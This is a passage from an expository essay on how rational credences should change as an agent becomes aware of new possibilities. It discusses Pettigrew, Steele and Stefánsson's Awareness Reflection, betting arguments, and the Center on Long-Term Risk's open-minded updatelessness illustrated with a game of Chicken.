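One might object that these are two kinds of liberal, so they should share the liberals' 1/3. Pettigrew replies that political groups can gain from having their position treated as a main category, so the levels of the classification are poor evidence of how many people hold each view. This is fair, but it also casts doubt on setting credences by counting categories at all. If you next discovered that conservatives divide into three groups, you would have six positions with credence 1/6 each, and your credence in "liberal" would fall back to 1/3, even though neither discovery need have given you any evidence about how many people are liberals.

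Pettigrew's more general reply to Conservatism is that Gallow's argument uses your old credences to evaluate the new ones, so it applies only while you still judge by the old ones. He assumes that the same evidence can permit more than one rational set of credences. If so, yours have authority for you only because they are yours, and an illness, a bereavement or a new idea can lead you to stop judging by them. A new idea typically does this when you realize that you would have started with different credences if you had known of the possibility. Usually only some of your credences are affected. Learning the concept *leftist* may unsettle your opinions about Jan's politics, but not your estimate of the number of white rhinos in the wild.

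Expansion also gives you a definite reason to reconsider your old credences. Suppose you gave credence 1/3 to each of the three original positions: that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You would then pay £1 for a bet on each position that returns £3 if it is correct. If she holds any of the three, you break even, but if she is a leftist, you lose £3. So the bets could lose you money and could never gain you any, which you can see only once you have thought of leftists. This argument avoids the dispute about which bookmakers are fair, because it doesn't find fault with your earlier self. It shows that you shouldn't keep the old credences now that you know as much as the bookmaker, but it doesn't determine what should replace them.

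If people may abandon their credences so easily, it seems they may also change them back and forth for no reason. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the evening, and you have learned nothing in between. We can measure the inaccuracy of a credence by its squared distance from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it doesn't. Your total inaccuracy is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If you had kept to 0.5 throughout, your total would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so you were certain to be more accurate with a steady credence.

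Pettigrew answers that in the evening you can no longer choose what you believed in the morning, only whether your evening credence in rain is 0.4 or 0.6. A credence of 0.4 has an inaccuracy of 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it doesn't. These figures are reversed for 0.6, so neither credence is certain to be more accurate.

This brings Pettigrew close to Jeffrey, who also let people change their minds without new evidence. It means his norms bind only people who choose to be bound by them. He holds that no norm governs when credences should lose their authority, and that we can only describe when they tend to lose it. If two people think of the same new possibility and only one is shaken by it, the one who is shaken need not keep her old credences, the other should keep hers, and neither has made a mistake.

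### A fall in credence that the agent can foresee

When the filmgoer adds dramas at 1/4 and keeps her other ratios, her credence in "thriller" falls from 1/2 to 3/8. This need not violate the martingale property, which requires her current credence to equal her current expectation of her later one. If she did not suspect that she would think of another genre, she expected her credence to stay at 1/2. If she paid 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the film is a thriller, the bet is now worth only 37.5 cents to her, but bad news can lower the value of a bet in the same way.

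Suppose instead that she is sure she will think of another genre by this evening and give it 1/4, but she now holds no probability in reserve and gives "thriller" 1/2. She then expects her credence in "thriller" to fall to 3/8, which violates the martingale property. A bookmaker who knows only what she knows can sell her a thriller ticket this morning for 50 cents and buy it back this evening for 37.5. So anyone who foresees an expansion has to hold some probability in reserve. This conclusion, like the rest of the argument about the cinema below, is an inference from the ratio rule and the martingale property.

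Her predictions also determine how large the reserve should be. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that she will think of another genre, and otherwise expects to stay at 1/2, her expected credence in "thriller" is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.45.

She should therefore give "thriller" and "comedy" 0.45 each now, which leaves 0.10 for genres she hasn't thought of. This is 40% of the 1/4 she would give a new genre. Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle has more force here than in the example about Jan. If she would give "thriller or comedy" less than 1 under every outcome of her plan, no average of those probabilities can equal 1, so she can't have that plan and also be certain that her present list is complete.

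Some bets avoid this problem. Suppose the bookmaker offers her a thriller ticket and refunds the price if the film is neither a thriller nor a comedy. Before she thinks of dramas, she values this ticket at 50 cents. Afterward she values it at her credence in "thriller" given "thriller or comedy", which is 3/8 ÷ 3/4 = 1/2, so the price is still 50 cents. The ratio rule keeps the price of every such ticket the same, so a bookmaker can't profit from her by trading them before and after she has a new idea.

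She could also be safe without following the ratio rule. If she knew that thinking of another genre would raise the price of this refundable ticket to 60 cents, a bookmaker could buy one from her at 50 and sell it back at 60. He would gain 10 cents if the film was a thriller or a comedy and lose nothing otherwise. But suppose the price is equally likely to move to 40 or 60 cents, and she will give the new genre a probability of 1/4 in either case. Then he doesn't know whether to buy or sell, although she is certain to break the ratio rule. Betting arguments therefore rule out only changes in the ratios that she could have predicted. When she thought of easy and hard language and became more confident of a thriller, she couldn't have predicted that the idea would favour thrillers.

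### Trusting a more aware self

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson look for norms for people who expect their awareness to grow. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach. Your credence is 0.4 that it will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy and 0.2 that the weather will be something you haven't thought of, which is in fact mist. Suppose also that you expect to be less confident of sunshine once you can say what the third possibility is. They think you should then be less confident now, because you have no reason to distrust your later self, who is just like you but aware of more.

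They call this Awareness Reflection. If you predict that the only thing that will happen before some later time is that you become more aware, your credence in any proposition should now equal your expected credence in it at that time. Let P⁺ be a set of credences that you might have when you are more aware. In its conditional form, the principle is

P(A | my later credences are P⁺) = P⁺(A).

Their Dutch book for the principle works like this. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your later credence in "sunny" will be 0.3, but your present credence in "sunny", on the assumption that it will be, is 0.4. A bookmaker sells you three bets at prices you consider fair:

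- for 20 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it is sunny and your later credence is 0.3;
- for 20 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if your later credence is not 0.3;
- for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if it is 0.3.

You have spent 45 cents. If your later credence is not 0.3, you collect 40 cents and have lost 5. If it is 0.3, you collect 10 cents, and the bookmaker then pays you 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is sunny. That ticket cancels your first bet, so you have again lost 5 cents.

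The bets depend only on how you expect your credence in sunshine to change, so neither you nor the bookmaker has to know anything about mist. The argument therefore works even though nobody can predict the content of a new idea. It doesn't apply to someone with no opinion about her later credences, and Steele and Stefánsson offer a weaker version of the principle that doesn't constrain her.

Steele and Stefánsson show that you can satisfy Awareness Reflection and still be certain that you will break the ratio rule. Suppose your credence is now 0.4 in "sunny" and 0.4 in "cloudy". You think it equally likely that these will become 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.2 and 0.6. Your expected future credence in each is 0.4, which matches your current credence, as Awareness Reflection requires. But the ratio between them, now 1:1, is certain to become 3:1 or 1:3. Steele and Stefánsson take this as a further reason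 to doubt the ratio rule, because the betting argument supports only Awareness Reflection, the weaker principle.

The two norms can lead to different choices. If you care only about your expected later credences, you will act as if they would stay at 0.4. If you dislike being unsure what you will think, you may stay at home rather than risk arriving at the beach just as you come to think clouds three times as likely as sunshine. Steele and Stefánsson defend a parallel principle for preferences, under which you should not prefer the beach now if you predict that you would prefer to stay at home once you were more aware.

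Awareness Reflection applies only if nothing else interferes with your thinking. Steele and Stefánsson exclude mind-altering drugs and experiences that would change your whole system of beliefs without making it better or worse. But they have also argued that you can't in general tell from credences alone whether a growth in awareness has left an agent's outlook stable. You would have to judge by how you came to think of the new possibility, which leaves you a good deal of discretion over whether the principle applies when you don't like what you expect to believe later.

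### Acting on possibilities that nobody can name

An agent who expects to become aware of new possibilities often has to act before that happens. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favor the proposal based on all the consequences she has thought of, but still decide against it because it may have others she hasn't.

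They represent her remaining worry by a catch-all with its own probability and utility. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the consequences she can name, and thinks that if one of them occurs, spraying will be better than not spraying by 10 units on average. That contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9 units in favour of spraying. The catch-all has the other 0.1, so if she maximizes expected utility and decides against spraying, she must think that the unnamed consequences would make spraying worse by more than 90 units on average. An observer can infer this from her choices. The method doesn't work if she suspects that every consequence on her list could divide further in an important way she can't imagine, because then she has no fully described case to compare with the others.

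Steele and Stefánsson regard this reasoning as ordinary. Someone who drives to work because "some unusual road incident" might happen to a cyclist doesn't first list the possible incidents. The policymaker can likewise base her estimates on past experience, such as how often new technologies have disrupted natural and social systems. Others treat such cases as special. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences they have never had, except for the value of discovery itself. Karni and Vierø (2017) interpret the utility of the catch-all as how much the agent likes surprises.

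Past experience helps less with judging which action would be best for everyone over the very long run. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes an expected value that explicitly includes possibilities we haven't conceived, and argues that we can't use it to compare strategies because our intuitions about which strategy is better don't account for those possibilities precisely enough. A later summary of the argument, *Cluelessness*, proposes that to justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we would have to expect an idealized version of ourselves, who could take every consequence into account, to find that the preferred action had a higher expected value.

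This is close to Awareness Reflection, with an ideal self in place of a later one. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that we could reach a conclusion about the ideal self's verdict without calculating expected values ourselves. The beach example supports this to some extent, since you can have an expectation about your later credence in sunshine without knowing about mist. But you have probably seen many weather forecasts turn out right or wrong, while nobody has a similar record of how actions turned out over thousands of years.

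### An opponent who benefits from your new idea

Awareness Reflection assumes that becoming more aware is good for an agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a case in which an opponent gains by making the agent more aware. The Center, a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, is concerned that AI systems might rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, and so commit when they have thought of the fewest possibilities.

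Its example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can perfectly predict her response. He dares if he predicts that she would then swerve, and swerves if he predicts that she would dare regardless. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash.

Once he has dared, swerving is better for Alice. But if her policy is to dare no matter what he does, he will foresee this and swerve. She can benefit from such a policy only if she is "updateless", meaning that she chooses the policy that looks best at the start of the game and doesn't reconsider it after seeing his move.

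Some opponents may be "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is. Let p be her initial probability that she is facing one. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal opponent and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected utility is −10p. If she swerves whenever her opponent dares, both kinds will dare and she gets −1. Swerving is therefore better if p > 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects her opponent to swerve. When he dares, it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would ignore this possibility and crash. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities she should have given the two kinds of opponent at the start of the game if she had known of both, and switches to the policy those probabilities favour. She still doesn't treat his move as evidence about which kind he is. For example, if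 she thinks she should have considered the two kinds equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open how Alice should choose these probabilities. It considers reverse Bayesianism, which would require her to keep the ratios between her old probabilities, but cites Mahtani, as well as Steele and Stefánsson, for the view that this can't be a general norm. The rule wouldn't help Alice anyway, because her old list contained only one kind of opponent. She has no ratio to keep, so p could be anything.

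A normal opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, but would have got 0 if she had been certain to keep her original policy. The Center calls an agent exploitable in this sense if an opponent's best move makes her aware of something, and the policy she then considers best does worse against him than her old one would have. This is a much milder failing than accepting a Dutch book, because she doesn't lose in every case. It also differs from exploitation in logical induction, which requires a trader's possible gains to have no limit.

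With p = 1/4, her two policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy once she is aware | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway | 0 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No policy is both unexploitable and best by the agent's revised probabilities. The Center describes a version of open-mindedness for each aim. In the first, she always follows the policy that is best by those probabilities. In the second, she does so unless it would make her exploitable, and then she keeps to a policy she found acceptable before she became aware of the new possibility. The Center prefers the first, because it thinks the second "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation".

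Their choice seems right for the game as they describe it. If Alice dared anyway, she would lose 1.5 units on average by her revised probabilities, and her only gain would be that normal opponents could no longer take advantage of her. But she revises her probabilities only over the possibilities that have occurred to her, and an opponent may influence which ones do. If he can choose what she thinks of, he will choose whatever leads her to give way. He can do this without deceiving her, because crazy opponents really are possible.

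The traditional rule about fair bookmakers would disregard this bookmaker's success, because he knew about crazy opponents and Alice didn't. That is reasonable for judging whether she was irrational, but she still lost a unit. An AI system that bargains with others can't require that they know no more than it does.

The Center also asks when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save computation, because it fears that new ideas would lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or because others respond better to an agent with a fixed policy. Alice could gain from fixing her policy before the game, since a normal opponent would then swerve, but a crazy one would still crash into her. To decide whether to take that risk, she would need some credence beforehand that her list of opponents was incomplete.
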